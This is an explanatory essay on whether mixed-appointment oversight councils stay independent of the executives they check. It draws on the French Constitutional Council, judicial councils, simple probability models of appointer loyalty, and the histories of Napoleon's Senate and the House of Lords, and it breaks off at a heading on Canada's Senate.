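# Can oversight councils with mixed appointment stay independent of the executives they check?

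## What is a mixed-appointment oversight body, and what does independence mean for it?

The French Constitutional Council reviews laws that parliament has passed and can block those that breach the constitution. It has nine appointed members, three named by the President of the Republic, three by the president of the National Assembly (the lower chamber) and three by the president of the Senate. Former presidents of the Republic are also members by right. Many countries and some companies have bodies with similarly mixed appointment. Judicial councils, which decide or advise on judges' careers, often combine members elected by judges with members chosen by politicians. Electoral commissions, regulators and some upper chambers also combine members chosen in different ways.

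An *executive* is the person or small group who runs an organisation day to day, such as a head of government or a company's chief executive. *Mixed appointment* means filling one body's seats by two or more routes: election, nomination by different institutions, or *co-optation*, in which sitting members choose new ones. An *appointer* is any person or institution entitled to fill a seat.

Members of the French Council serve nine years and normally cannot serve again. They have *staggered terms*, with a third of them leaving every three years. The French government's information service explains in vie-publique.fr's *Quelle est la composition du Conseil constitutionnel* that a long, non-renewable term is meant to secure the members' independence and the continuity of their work. Under the 1958 ordinance that governs the Constitutional Council, members may not hold elected office, sit in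 the government, practise as lawyers or accept a public post during their term. No appointer can recall them. Only the Council can record that a member has forfeited the seat, for instance by taking an incompatible job or losing civil rights. Lawyers call a rule that limits dismissal to stated causes *removal protection*.

All this is *legal independence*, the protection written in the rules. *Actual independence* is members' freedom from pressure in practice, which is much harder to observe. A dispute in October 2026 involved both. In a podcast, Richard Ferrand, the Council's president, had dismissed presidential candidate Marine Le Pen's plan to amend the constitution by referendum without going through parliament. Lawmakers from her party, National Rally, and an allied group asked the Council to declare that he had forfeited his office, because members must not take public positions on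 questions that may come before them (Boursorama, *Le RN et l'UDR saisissent le Conseil constitutionnel*). The Council refused. Its oldest member, Alain Juppé, replied that only the Council could make such a finding and that Ferrand had merely described the law in force (Journal du Net, *Le Conseil constitutionnel rejette la demande de démission de Richard Ferrand*).

So the legal protection held. But President Emmanuel Macron had named Ferrand, an early ally, in 2025, and Ferrand had named Juppé in 2019, while president of the National Assembly. Mediapart reported at the time that Ferrand had not made that choice alone. A council with three formal appointers may therefore have fewer in practice, though this does not mean that Juppé misread the law.

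Parliament's check on nominees is weak. Its law committees can block a nominee only if three-fifths of the votes cast are against the appointment. Blick noted in *La France devient-elle la République des copains de Macron* that 59 votes against Ferrand would have blocked him. He survived by one vote because National Rally, which wanted him out twenty months later, abstained. The constitutional lawyer Benjamin Morel told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Wichtige Ernennungen*, that there are hardly any controls on such presidential appointments and that the problem goes beyond Macron.

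### Independence, partisanship, capture and deadlock

A council is independent when its members decide on the merits, whoever chose them. It can be independent and still rule for the executive. In April 2023, for example, France's Constitutional Council approved President Macron's pension reform amid street protests (JURIST, *France Constitutional Council approves pension reform amidst renewed protests*, 2023). That ruling alone is not evidence that the Council was subservient to him.

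Striking down a law doesn't prove independence either. In January 2024 the Council threw out large parts of an immigration law that, according to Hummel, Macron himself had referred to it. Mediapart reported that the Council kept much of the government's original bill and removed additions that the right and far right had forced into it. The interior minister was delighted, while Jordan Bardella, the president of National Rally, called the ruling a "coup by the judges, with the backing of the president". The ruling could have come from an independent council or from one that wanted to please the president. Members' votes over many cases in which their own appointer stood to lose would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot collect it in France because members swear to keep the votes confidential. This secrecy protects members from angry appointers, but it also hides any loyalty to them.

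*Partisanship* means that members vote with the party or faction that chose them. David Kosař, Katarína Šipulová and Ondřej Kadlec interviewed more than 130 judges, politicians and lawyers in six European jurisdictions. In *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth-Branch Institutions* (2024), they report that several judges on the Slovak judicial council openly admitted they would never vote in apparent conflict with the politician who had nominated them.

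A partisan council can still restrain an executive if the executive's rivals hold enough of the seats. When one party wins all the appointing offices, the council stops resisting, even though no member has changed behaviour. Kosař and colleagues regard this as normal in parliamentary systems, where the same political force usually controls both the legislature and the government.

An oversight body is *captured* when it comes to serve those it is meant to oversee. *Packing* is filling many seats at once, or adding seats, to change a body's majority. On Madagascar's nine-member High Constitutional Court, the head of state fills three seats, and the two chambers of parliament and the council of the judiciary fill two each. Colonel Michaël Randrianirina took the oath as head of state in October 2025. By June 2026 his regime had installed five of the nine judges, three by his own appointment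 and two through the National Assembly, as allAfrica reported in *Madagascar*. The Assembly had complained in May of "resistance" from the two judges then holding its seats. The justice minister had also spoken of an order to prosecute four members for plotting to destabilise the state, because they had reportedly favoured hearing a petition against the head of state. Only the five new judges' rulings can show whether they will serve the regime, but they know that colleagues seen as opposing it faced possible prosecution.

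Groups other than the executive can also capture an oversight body. In Slovakia and Georgia, according to Kosař and colleagues, judges captured the judicial councils that oversee them. Their article describes councils in which a judicial elite rewarded its allies and suppressed critics.

*Deadlock* is a failure to decide, or to fill seats, because no side can reach the required majority. It tends to affect bodies whose designers tried hardest to prevent the other failures, since a rule that gives the opposition a say in appointments also lets it block them. Deadlock helps the executive if the executive can act until the council objects, but stops it from acting if it needs the council's consent.

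### Why divide the power to appoint

The oldest argument for mixing sources of power is about whole constitutions. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, argued in *The Histories* (Loeb translation, 1923) that every simple form of government decays from within. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule. He wrote that Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, therefore combined all three forms so that each would restrain the others and keep the state balanced.

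Polybius then listed the checks in the Roman version. A consul commanded the army, but only the senate could send it grain, clothing and pay, and the senate could replace him when his year ended. The people ratified or rejected his treaties, and he had to account to them when he left office. If a single tribune objected, the senate could not reach a final decision or even meet. Ordinary citizens depended on the senate for public contracts and for the judges in most large civil suits. On this account, each part stays in its place because the others can harm it. Polybius did not think the balance was permanent, and he expected Rome to decline too.

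*The Federalist 51*, a 1788 defense of the proposed United States constitution that scholars generally credit to James Madison, argues that each department of government needs "a will of its own". The members of each department should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on the others for their pay. Above all, they need both the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others.

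Read strictly, that principle rules out any council to which the executive names even one member. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because their office demands special qualifications and because permanent tenure would "soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. The nine-year French term follows the same reasoning, though it offers weaker protection than permanent tenure. Madison also disliked the opposite solution, an authority that appoints itself. Such a body is independent of society as a whole, and he thought it might side with an unjust majority as easily as with the minority it was meant to protect, or turn against both.

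Of Madison's arguments, his case for a senate bears most directly on mixed appointment. He argued in *The Federalist 62* that a second chamber "doubles the security to the people" because a plot then needs the consent of two bodies, and that collusion grows less likely the more the two differ. By this reasoning, the number of appointers matters less than how different they are, so three appointers from one party add little protection beyond what one provides. Madison also conceded that such a complicated check would sometimes block good measures along with bad ones.

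Polybius and Madison both wrote about separate institutions that confront each other. A mixed council puts the rivals in one body, and neither writer explains why its members would check the executive instead of bargaining with it or merely quarrelling.

A newer body of theory concerns the *fourth branch*, the scholarly term for institutions outside the legislature, the executive and the courts, such as electoral commissions, central banks and human rights commissions. Kosař and colleagues draw on Mark Tushnet's book *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) and Tarun Khaitan's article "Guarantor Institutions" (2021) to identify three features that such bodies share. Each protects a norm that ordinary politics should not renegotiate, such as fair elections or stable money. Politicians have a conflict of interest because keeping to the norm may hurt the current majority in the short run. Courts are a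 poor substitute because applying the norm still takes political judgement, for example over electoral boundaries. According to Khaitan, such a body needs the following to work: expertise and capacity, independence from anyone with an interest in frustrating the norm, and accountability to bodies with an interest in upholding it.

Kosař and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed judicial council that look alike from outside. In an inter-branch council, the legislature, the executive and the judiciary each send representatives to act as their agents, and in the purest version each branch can recall its representatives at will. In a fourth-branch council, the members are trustees who follow their own judgement of the public interest, and no appointer can remove them at will. Some are lay people, and bodies such as the bar, law schools, the ombudsperson or the audit office choose them. Anyone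 trying to take over such a council would have to pressure several professions at once.

The authors prefer trustees, whereas Madison expected officials to be self-interested and designed around that. They acknowledge that their case is theoretical. They know of no pure fourth-branch council, and they report that some fourth-branch institutions work well while others have been captured. They also leave it to empirical research to determine whether Khaitan's three conditions are enough. The bar or the ombudsperson's office can also fall under political control, in which case the problem has only moved from the council to those bodies.

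### What the council can do

An executive can ignore an independent council that has no powers. The powers of oversight bodies range roughly from advice through delay and veto to dismissal, and the French Council has some power at each level. It gives opinions, for example when the president assumes emergency powers. When someone refers a new statute to it, the statute cannot take effect until the Council has ruled. A provision it finds unconstitutional cannot become law. It can also rule, by an absolute majority of its members, that the president is no longer able to perform the duties of the office.

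Much depends on who can invoke these powers. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer a statute, so a parliamentary minority can seek a veto. The most drastic power, ruling on the president's capacity, can be used only at the request of the government, which is made up of the president's own ministers.

The power to delay a decision can be more useful than it seems. In *The Federalist 63* Madison defended a senate that could "suspend the blow" until the public had recovered its judgement. He was less sure about giving a president an absolute veto over the legislature, because he feared that the president would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Strong powers also make a council's seats more attractive to capture. The regime in Madagascar moved against judges who could hear a case against the head of state, and it would have had little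 reason to move against a panel of advisers. Formal powers also need public support. Madison pointed out that the British House of Lords, though hereditary and rich, had failed to defend itself against the elected chamber.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the companies that develop them. A council overseeing it may have to restrain a company's chief executive, whom a board can in principle dismiss, or a head of government who wants to direct the technology and whom no company board can remove. To stay independent of both, the council needs appointers whom neither controls, even when the two work together.

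## How do seats, terms and voting rules decide who controls the council?

Imagine several appointers who each fill the same number of seats on a council. Each is loyal to the executive with probability p, independently of the others, like separate tosses of the same weighted coin. Members vote as their appointers would wish. If the number of appointers, k, is odd, the executive controls the council when more than half of them are loyal. The probability of that is

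$$P = \sum_{j>k/2} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

where j is the number of loyal appointers. With three appointers, the executive can have all three or exactly two. If p is 0.3, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, because there are three possible pairs. The total is 0.216, against 0.3 for a sole appointer, and with five appointers it falls to 0.163. But if p is 0.6, dividing the power in the same way raises the executive's chance from 0.6 to 0.648 and then 0.683.

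This follows from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if each juror is independently right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. *Accord* (2026), a design for panels of jurors on a blockchain, also covers the opposite case, in which each juror is usually wrong and a larger panel is more likely to err. Applied to a council, the theorem means that extra appointers help only if a typical appointer is more likely than not to resist the executive.

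### When one party wins everything

In practice, appointers are rarely independent of each other. One wave of elections can give the same party the presidency and both chambers of parliament, so appointers who never speak to each other may still owe their offices to the same party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause can correlate votes even when no voter influences another.

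A model described by Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, covers the cases between full independence and full correlation. Each voter follows an outside "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the leader has the same probability p as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². Let the leader be the country's dominant party, and let each appointer follow it half the time, which gives a correlation of 0.25. The executive's chance of controlling the council is then:

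| Chance that each appointer is loyal | Link between appointers | One appointer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 0.3 | follow the party half the time | 0.300 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| 0.3 | always follow the party | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.6 | follow the party half the time | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| 0.6 | always follow the party | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

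When p is 0.3, this moderate correlation removes half the benefit of having three appointers, and going from three to five then adds almost nothing. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of language models that vote in groups, gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a correlated group is equivalent to: N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation. By this formula, five appointers with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and adding more appointers could never raise that figure above four.

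These averages obscure the most important case, in which the dominant party backs the executive. In the example with p at 0.3, a sole appointer is then loyal with probability 0.65, and having three appointers raises the executive's chance of controlling the council to 0.72. If the dominant party opposes the executive, a sole appointer is loyal with probability 0.15, and having three lowers the chance of control to 0.06. Several appointers therefore protect the council well while the executive's party is weak, but they make executive control more likely than a sole appointer would once that party has swept the elections.

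The American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made a similar argument about whole constitutions in their article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". According to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they challenged Madison's idea that ambition in one branch checks ambition in another. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) summarises their view as the parties checking each other. When Republicans in Congress resist a Democratic president, they may be defending their party rather than Congress, so the resistance can disappear when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

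The formula also assumes that the executive appoints none of the members, but on many councils the executive is one of the appointers. France's president needs only one of the other two appointers for a majority. If each of those is independently loyal with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one is loyal is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, more than double the 0.216 above. On Madagascar's constitutional court, the head of state needs only one of the three other appointers, and the same assumption gives a probability of 0.66. If the executive were one of five equal appointers, it would need two allies, and the probability would be 0.35.

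### Staggered terms

Staggered terms delay a takeover by a party that has just won every appointing office. Under the French rotation, three of nine seats come up for renewal every three years. A new appointer who started with no allies on the council and filled every open seat would have three allies after the first renewal and six, a majority, after the second. The second renewal would come three to six years after the appointer took office, depending on when in the cycle that happened. If all starting points in the cycle were equally likely, an executive who could serve only one five-year term would reach a majority about two times in three.

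If three appointers each fill one seat at every renewal and one party holds two of the three offices, that party has two seats after the first renewal, four after the second and six after the third. It therefore takes six to nine years to gain a majority. With only one office, it would never have more than three seats. The ordinance that governs France's Constitutional Council started this rotation by setting terms of three, six or nine years for the first members, and each appointer named one member to each group.

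Early resignations shorten these periods. The party with two offices has four seats after the second renewal, so if one opponent then leaves a seat that its offices fill, the party gains a majority three years sooner. A sole appointer has three seats after the first renewal, and two early departures would give it a majority within its first three years in office.

The benefit of resigning early depends on the successor's term. If each successor gets a full nine years, a loyal member can resign while an ally holds the appointing power, which keeps the seat with their side for longer. French law prevents this by having a replacement serve only the rest of the old term. However, a replacement who has served less than three years may then be appointed to a full term, which gives them a reason to please whoever will make that appointment. A resigning member stays until a successor is appointed,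 which must happen within a month, so a resignation should not leave the Council short of members.

American commissions have shorter cycles. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has five members with five-year terms. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms*, one term ends every 5 June, regardless of when the Senate confirms the next member. A president who took office in January with no allies on the commission could fill a third seat after about two years and four months, giving those appointees a majority, if the Senate acted at once.

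*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (2008) found that presidents were taking longer and longer to appoint a majority from their own party to independent agencies, though Devins and Lewis had set out to show that commissioners leave so often that presidents gain control quickly. They attribute the delay to polarisation, since opposition senators used holds and other tactics to slow appointments. But polarisation also made a majority more useful to the president once it came, because a commissioner's party had become a better guide to the commissioner's views. Appointees from the president's party were therefore less likely to disagree with the president, which means that p in the formula had moved closer to 1 for each member of the majority.

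Staggered terms can also make a council more politically mixed. The Venice Commission (2022), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised a 2017 Polish bill that would have given all members of the judicial council a joint term. The Commission argued that members who serve together are more likely to differ politically if different parliaments elected them. Replacing everyone at once may produce a politically uniform council.

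### Supermajority appointment

A supermajority rule protects a council by giving the minority a veto. If parliament has to elect members by three-fifths, any bloc with more than 40% of the votes can block every candidate. Under a two-thirds rule, a bloc needs just over a third. The French rule instead requires three-fifths to reject a nominee, so any bloc with more than 40% can ensure a nominee is approved.

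Parties that can veto each other's candidates may agree on moderates. They may also divide the seats and each fill their share with loyalists. If they do neither, the seats stay empty or the old members stay on.

A single vacancy favours moderates because the parties cannot divide it, while several vacancies at once make it easier for them to strike a deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center describes how the Obama administration nominated a Democrat and a Republican together to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Devins and Lewis found that opposition senators used delay to make presidents fill the opposition's seats with people loyal to that party, rather than with turncoats as the two had first suspected. Such bargaining keeps the executive's opponents on the commission, but it favours partisans, and whichever party has the extra seat wins the votes that divide on party lines.

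Whether new members are appointed on time depends on who gains from waiting. In Spain, where parliament elects the judicial council by a three-fifths majority, outgoing members stayed on for more than five years after their terms ended. A party that likes the current members has little reason to agree on new ones.

Constitution writers add a default rule for cases in which parliament cannot agree. The Venice Commission warns that this rule should not discourage the parties from reaching agreement, and suggests that an outcome unattractive to both sides may help. A common default lowers the required majority in later rounds of voting. The Commission notes that a party may then not look for a compromise in the first round if it knows its candidate will win in a later one. For example, a party with 52% of the seats can let a three-fifths vote fail and win the next round alone if that round requires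 only a simple majority.

The default matters so much because neither side will accept a candidate it likes less than what the default would give it. Suppose all candidates lie on a line from 0 (the minority's ideal) to 1 (the majority's ideal). If the default is a simple majority vote, the majority can expect a candidate at 1 and will reject anyone else. If the default is a coin toss between the two parties' favourites, each side expects 0.5 on average, so a candidate near the middle gives both sides about what they expect from the toss, without the risk of losing it.

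Countries seldom fill such seats by chance. The Venice Commission prefers proportional voting or the involvement of other institutions. In a 2020 opinion on Bulgaria, it suggested temporarily letting the president or an independent official, such as the ombudsman, choose some members. But proportional voting turns the quota into law, and passing the choice to the president lets the majority benefit from deadlock if the president belongs to its party.

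The right threshold depends on the balance of parties in parliament. The Commission generally prefers two-thirds, but in 2020 it accepted three-fifths for Moldova because a majority that nobody can reach offers no protection. In 2021 it supported a two-thirds rule for Serbia but noted that a single party dominated the National Assembly and could easily reach that threshold. It recommended eligibility rules to put some distance between the members and party politics. Like divided appointment, a supermajority rule is weakest when one party dominates.

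### Who holds the deciding vote?

A jointly approved member can take the seat only if two opposed groups both consent. Suppose the executive's side chooses four members of a council, its opponents choose four, and both must accept the ninth. If the eight vote on party lines, the ninth decides every contested case, so the executive needs to win over only one person. With three members on each side and three jointly approved, it would need two of the three. If each of those three independently has a 0.3 probability of siding with the executive, the jury formula again gives a 0.216 probability that at least two do.

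*Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board* (Waller, 1998) presents a model in which two hostile parties agree on a neutral board member out of self-interest. The board, such as a central bank's, has three seats with three-period terms, and one term ends every period. One party would like policy at 0 and its rival at 1. The president's party nominates each member, and the senate, which the rival party controls, confirms or rejects the nominee. The board adopts the policy of its median member, whose position lies between those of the other two.

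Suppose that both remaining board members favour the same policy, m. If the president nominates a partisan, policy stays at m for now because the median is still m. But the partisan will still be on the board after one of the others leaves, and may then move policy away from m. The senate therefore has good reason to reject the partisan, and it loses nothing now by doing so, because the two remaining members will keep setting policy at m. So the president nominates someone who also favours m. This result requires elections to be frequent relative to the length of board terms, so that the rejecting party may soon be the one that nominates, which offsets the president's advantage of moving first.

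In this benchmark case policy never changes, although neither party is trying to be moderate. The result also requires permanently divided government, constant election odds and parties that are neutral about risk. Relaxing any of these makes policy less stable, although Waller found that it generally remains steadier than in models where the winner of an election sets policy. Longer terms or a larger board usually make policy steadier. In the model, both parties also know each candidate's views completely, which real parties don't. The journal version, *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (Waller, 2000), still has perfectly steady policy in its benchmark case.

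Confirmation appears to moderate appointments only under divided government, when the president's allies don't control the vote. Votes at the US Federal Reserve give this some support. *Does Partisan Heritage Matter?* (2002) reports that governors nominated and confirmed by the same party preferred significantly looser monetary policy than everyone else on the committee that sets interest rates. The open partisans on other American commissions fit this pattern poorly, probably because those commissions in practice reserve some seats for the opposition, which lets the parties trade seats instead of agreeing on a moderate.

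### Co-optation and the first members

Co-optation takes the choice away from outside appointers, but it strengthens whichever faction is already ahead. If members choose successors by simple majority, a faction with five of nine seats can fill every vacancy and hold all nine within nine years. Partial co-optation has the same effect. If outsiders choose six members, who then choose three more, a 4–2 majority among the six can become 7–2 on the full council. If each choice requires five of the six votes, any two members can block a candidate, so the last three members need support from both factions.

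A screening rule can also lead to co-optation, where a council's members choose who joins them. North Macedonia planned to have its judicial council give candidates for the seats that judges elect a set of tests, including psychological ones. The Venice Commission objected in 2019 that this was likely to replace free election with co-optation.

The first members of a self-appointing council matter most, because they choose their successors and, through them, all later members. If outsiders appoint the members instead, they can correct a bad start, but slowly. If one party names all nine members of a staggered council and then loses every appointing office, it still holds six seats after the first renewal and keeps its majority until the second renewal, six years after the founding. A founding party that expects to lose power therefore has a strong reason to choose loyalists carefully. Requiring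 its rivals' consent to the first members would limit this, but only if the founders need the rivals' votes to create the council.

### Reappointment and life after office

Even members who are not loyal when they arrive can become so during their term. A member who wants a second term has to please whoever will decide on it, who may not be the original appointer. A single long term removes this incentive. The Venice Commission welcomed a Moldovan plan to rule out immediate re-election and lengthen the term to six years.

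Council members may still need a job when their term ends. France bars members from accepting a public post only during their term, and the hope of getting one later could influence them just as much. Garoupa and Ginsburg discuss this problem for judges on judicial councils in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Judicial Councils*. Judges have a stronger incentive than lay members to defend the profession's interests while on the council, because they return to careers in the court system, while lay members return to work that may have nothing to do with it.

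This incentive is stronger in some countries than in others because judges' careers differ. In much of continental Europe and in Japan, judges join the judiciary young and are assessed for promotion throughout their careers. Judges in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States usually reach the bench after long careers as lawyers and have few promotions left to seek, so Garoupa and Ginsburg expect them to be less sensitive to pressure. This is a reason to fill any oversight council with members who are near the end of their careers or whose next employer has no tie to the executive.

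### Independence against accountability

Freeing members from every appointer raises the question of whom they answer to. Garoupa and Ginsburg treat this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and has its own interests. Here, society is the principal and judges are its agents. Most people know little about the courts and have no reason to study them, while a well-informed minority of lawyers and interest groups would like to influence the judges. A judicial council stands between society and judges, much as a company's board stands between shareholders and managers. It is meant to limit both self-serving behavior by judges and political pressure on them, but the judges or an outside group can capture the council itself.

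*The Economics of Judicial Councils* (Garoupa and Ginsburg, 2007) treats a majority of judges on a council as a sign that it exists to protect independence, and a minority as a sign that it exists to hold judges accountable. It predicts that where judges are powerful, for instance because they can strike down laws, councils will have wide powers but fewer judges, since outsiders will want more control over them. The paper's data from many countries gave such predictions mixed support.

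One theory is that no balance between judges' independence and accountability is likely to be permanent. When judges are weak and dependent on politicians, reformers give them more independence. Judges often use it to gain influence over policy, which leads to demands for accountability. If a small group then takes control of the oversight, judges can end up dependent again. Brazil went through much of this cycle. Its military rulers created a council of Supreme Court judges in 1977, probably to restrain the lower courts. The 1988 constitution abolished it and left judges with almost no oversight while greatly widening their role. In 2004, after complaints that the courts had become political, Brazil created a new council with nine judges and six other members. The theory can explain a move in either direction, so it is better at describing such reforms afterwards than at predicting them.

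Garoupa and Ginsburg expect several appointers to produce a more varied council than one would, whether each fills a quota of seats or one nominates and another confirms. But they also argue that judges can dominate a council on which they are a minority, because the other members depend on them for information and expertise. Israel's panel for choosing judges had two ministers, two members of parliament, two lawyers from the bar association and three Supreme Court justices. As of 2008, they reported, it had never appointed a justice over the objections of the sitting ones. Part of the explanation may be that the justices and lawyers together formed a majority, with five of the nine seats. Dependence on others for information is harder to fix by redistributing seats. A council that oversees an executive has to get much of its information from the executive's staff, so even a majority of independent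 members may never hear about a decision they would have objected to.

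## When have partly appointed upper chambers held back a government?

An upper chamber has an advantage over most oversight bodies because a government normally has to send it every bill, so its members know what the government wants to do. In *House of Lords reform*, the political scientist Meg Russell (2023) listed 79 countries with two-chamber parliaments. At least some members of the upper chamber are appointed in 44 of them, and voters directly elect the whole chamber in only 20. In parliamentary systems, the upper chamber can often only delay a law.

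### Napoleon's Senate

The Sénat conservateur had the job of guarding the French constitution of December 1799, and on paper it was very independent. Article 16, reproduced by UNJF, a French online law university, let the Senate fill its own vacancies by choosing among three candidates, one from each of two legislative assemblies and one from the First Consul, Napoleon Bonaparte. Members served for life and nobody could remove them. According to *Le Palais du Luxembourg sous les deux Empires* (Lacroix, 2019), a history of the Senate's palace, senators also met in private, could annul unconstitutional acts of the other assemblies, and earned 25,000 francs a year, the highest salary in the republic after the consuls', so that they would not need bribes.

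Bonaparte weakened the Senate from the start. Emmanuel Sieyès, whose plan was the basis for the constitution, had wanted a senate that could remove a head of state who threatened to become a tyrant, but the final text left out that power. The constitution let the Senate choose the consuls but named the first three itself. As he turned the republic into a monarchy, Bonaparte created estates for senators, each with a house and an income of 20,000 to 25,000 francs a year, which nearly doubled a senator's pay. He set up fewer than forty while the Senate grew to 120 members, so most senators could only hope for one. From 1802 he could name senators himself, and he later brought in relatives, ministers and generals. According to Lacroix, the Senate approved every extra levy of troops he asked for between 1804 and 1814.

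The Senate deposed Napoleon in April 1814, after allied armies had taken Paris at the end of March while he and his troops were still outside the city. The allies wanted to negotiate with some other French authority, and Talleyrand, Napoleon's former foreign minister, convened the Senate on 1 April without the legal right to do so. About twenty senators had already been meeting in secret for days, and 64 of the 90 senators in Paris attended. They formed a provisional government that evening and declared Napoleon deposed the next day. They accused him, among other things, of destroying the independence of the courts. As guardian of the constitution, the Senate could have raised that charge years earlier.

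The senators also used their new constitution to keep their own seats and estates, though Louis XVIII soon abolished the Senate. Life tenure and co-optation had produced no resistance while Napoleon controlled the army and the senators' rewards, but they preserved a body with enough legal authority to replace him once foreign armies had beaten him.

### The House of Lords

Most members of Britain's House of Lords are life peers, whom the monarch appoints on the prime minister's advice. Until 1999 the chamber also included hundreds of hereditary peers, who gave the Conservatives a lasting advantage. In 1909 the Lords rejected a Liberal budget by a margin of 275 votes, the second-largest government defeat in the chamber's modern history according to the Conservative peer Alistair Lexden (2020). George V promised the Liberal prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that he would create hundreds of Liberal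 peers if the Lords kept resisting, but he first insisted on another general election. In August 1911 the Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. The act replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for about two years, which a 1949 act cut to about one.

So the threat of packing worked without a single new peer. For decades afterwards, the Conservatives kept their advantage in numbers but held back from using it against Labour's main promises. The Lord Speaker, Forsyth (2026), points out in *Rewiring politics* that Labour had only 16 peers in 1945. Clement Attlee's government still founded the National Health Service and nationalised a range of industries.

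The House of Lords Act 1999 removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers, and no party has held a majority since. Russell reports that in 2023 roughly a quarter of the members were crossbenchers, who belong to no party group. The table adds up the defeats that UK Parliament (2024) lists for each session and uses Forsyth's figure for 2024–26.

| Parliament | Government | Defeats in the Lords | Per year, roughly |
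|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–05 | Labour | 245 | 65 |
| 2005–10 | Labour | 175 | 35 |
| 2010–15 | Conservative and Liberal Democrat | 100 | 20 |
| 2015–17 | Conservative | 98 | 50 |
| 2017–19 | Conservative | 70 | 30 |
| 2019–24 | Conservative | 410 | 90 |
| 2024–26 (first session only) | Labour | 145 | 80 |

By comparison, a Conservative government lost only 20 votes in the 1992–93 session, according to Hansard (1994). The same explanation fits the low figure for 2010–15, when two of the three largest parties governed together, so the government started each vote with more peers on its side. Defeats more than doubled once the Liberal Democrats went into opposition.

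The last Conservative government lost votes in the Lords slightly more often per year than Labour has, although its party was also the largest in the chamber. In *Can Starmer stop the Tory dinosaurs blocking the House of Lords?*, Croft (2026) reported Labour politicians' complaint that Conservative peers were using superior numbers to thwart the government, which may well describe how those peers vote. But when neither main party has a majority, the crossbenchers and smaller parties decide the result even if both main parties vote on party lines, much as the jointly approved members described earlier do.

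### What a defeat in the Lords achieves

Counting defeats gives only a rough idea of influence, because the House of Commons can reverse them. In Russell's account, peers usually press hardest where the government's own MPs are uneasy. Ministers may accept a defeat if they fear a rebellion in the Commons. Otherwise they ask MPs to overturn it, and the peers generally back down. Governments have needed the Parliament Acts to override the Lords only four times since 1949, most recently in 2004.

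In the 2019–21 session the House of Lords made 1,029 amendments to government bills, only 83 of them through government defeats. Ministers accepted or proposed the rest, often in response to points that peers had raised. The total overstates the chamber's influence, since some of these amendments must have been corrections that ministers would have made anyway. But counting only defeats would understate it, because ministers who expect to lose have a reason to concede before a vote.

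In November 2020 the House of Lords removed clauses from the Internal Market Bill that would have authorised ministers to break international law. The government lost the two votes by margins of 268 and 259, its largest defeats in the Lords since 1999, as Lexden noted. The government dropped the clauses the following month, but only after reaching an agreement with the European Union, so it is hard to say how much the votes mattered.

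The Police Bill is a clearer example of the Lords holding back a government. In January 2022 peers defeated the government 14 times in one day, the most since the 1999 reform. Russell told PoliticsHome that ministers had added a whole set of measures, including new criminal offences, after the Commons had passed the bill. The Lords rejected many of them. The government later put several of the measures into a new bill, which went through the Commons first.

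### Who chooses the peers?

No law limits how many peers a prime minister may appoint. The House of Lords Appointments Commission, set up in 2000, selects some crossbenchers and vets party nominees, but the prime minister can ignore its advice. Horne (2026) recalls in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that Boris Johnson did so when he gave a seat to the Conservative donor Peter Cruddas. In 2012 David Cameron asked the commission to limit its own nominations to two a year. Forsyth counts 19 such nominations since then, compared with 59 in the previous 11 years. Prime ministers also pick some crossbenchers themselves. Nathanson-Tanner (2025) notes in *The Irresistible Temptations of Patronage* that every prime minister this century has given peerages to people retiring from certain public offices, who then join the crossbenches.

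Prime ministers can appoint any number of life peers, but this power has not given any of them a majority in the House of Lords since 1999. Life peers keep their seats after the prime minister who chose them leaves office, so each government inherits its predecessors' appointees. By Russell's figures, Labour had about 175 of some 820 peers in 2023 and would have needed about 470 new peers for a majority of its own. Keir Starmer, prime minister from 2024 to 2026, appointed 148 life peers by Horne's count and still left office without a majority there.

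Starmer's government removed the last hereditary peers, whose right to sit ended on 29 April 2026. Since 1999 they had filled vacancies through by-elections in which members of the Lords voted, so they did not owe their seats to a prime minister. According to the House of Lords Library, there were 85 of them in March 2026, including 44 Conservatives and four from Labour. Twenty-nine returned as life peers, including 15 Conservatives. The government had agreed to most of these peerages after talks with the opposition about passing the bill that removed the hereditary peers. In *Starmer’s Lords legacy is his leadership in microcosm*, Brake (2026), who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, described the deal as buying off opposition.

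The peers therefore still had bargaining power, even though the Commons could eventually have overridden them. But the act closed one of the few routes into the chamber that bypassed party leaders. Forsyth estimates that party leaders have in effect chosen 90% of the current members.

### Canada's Senate

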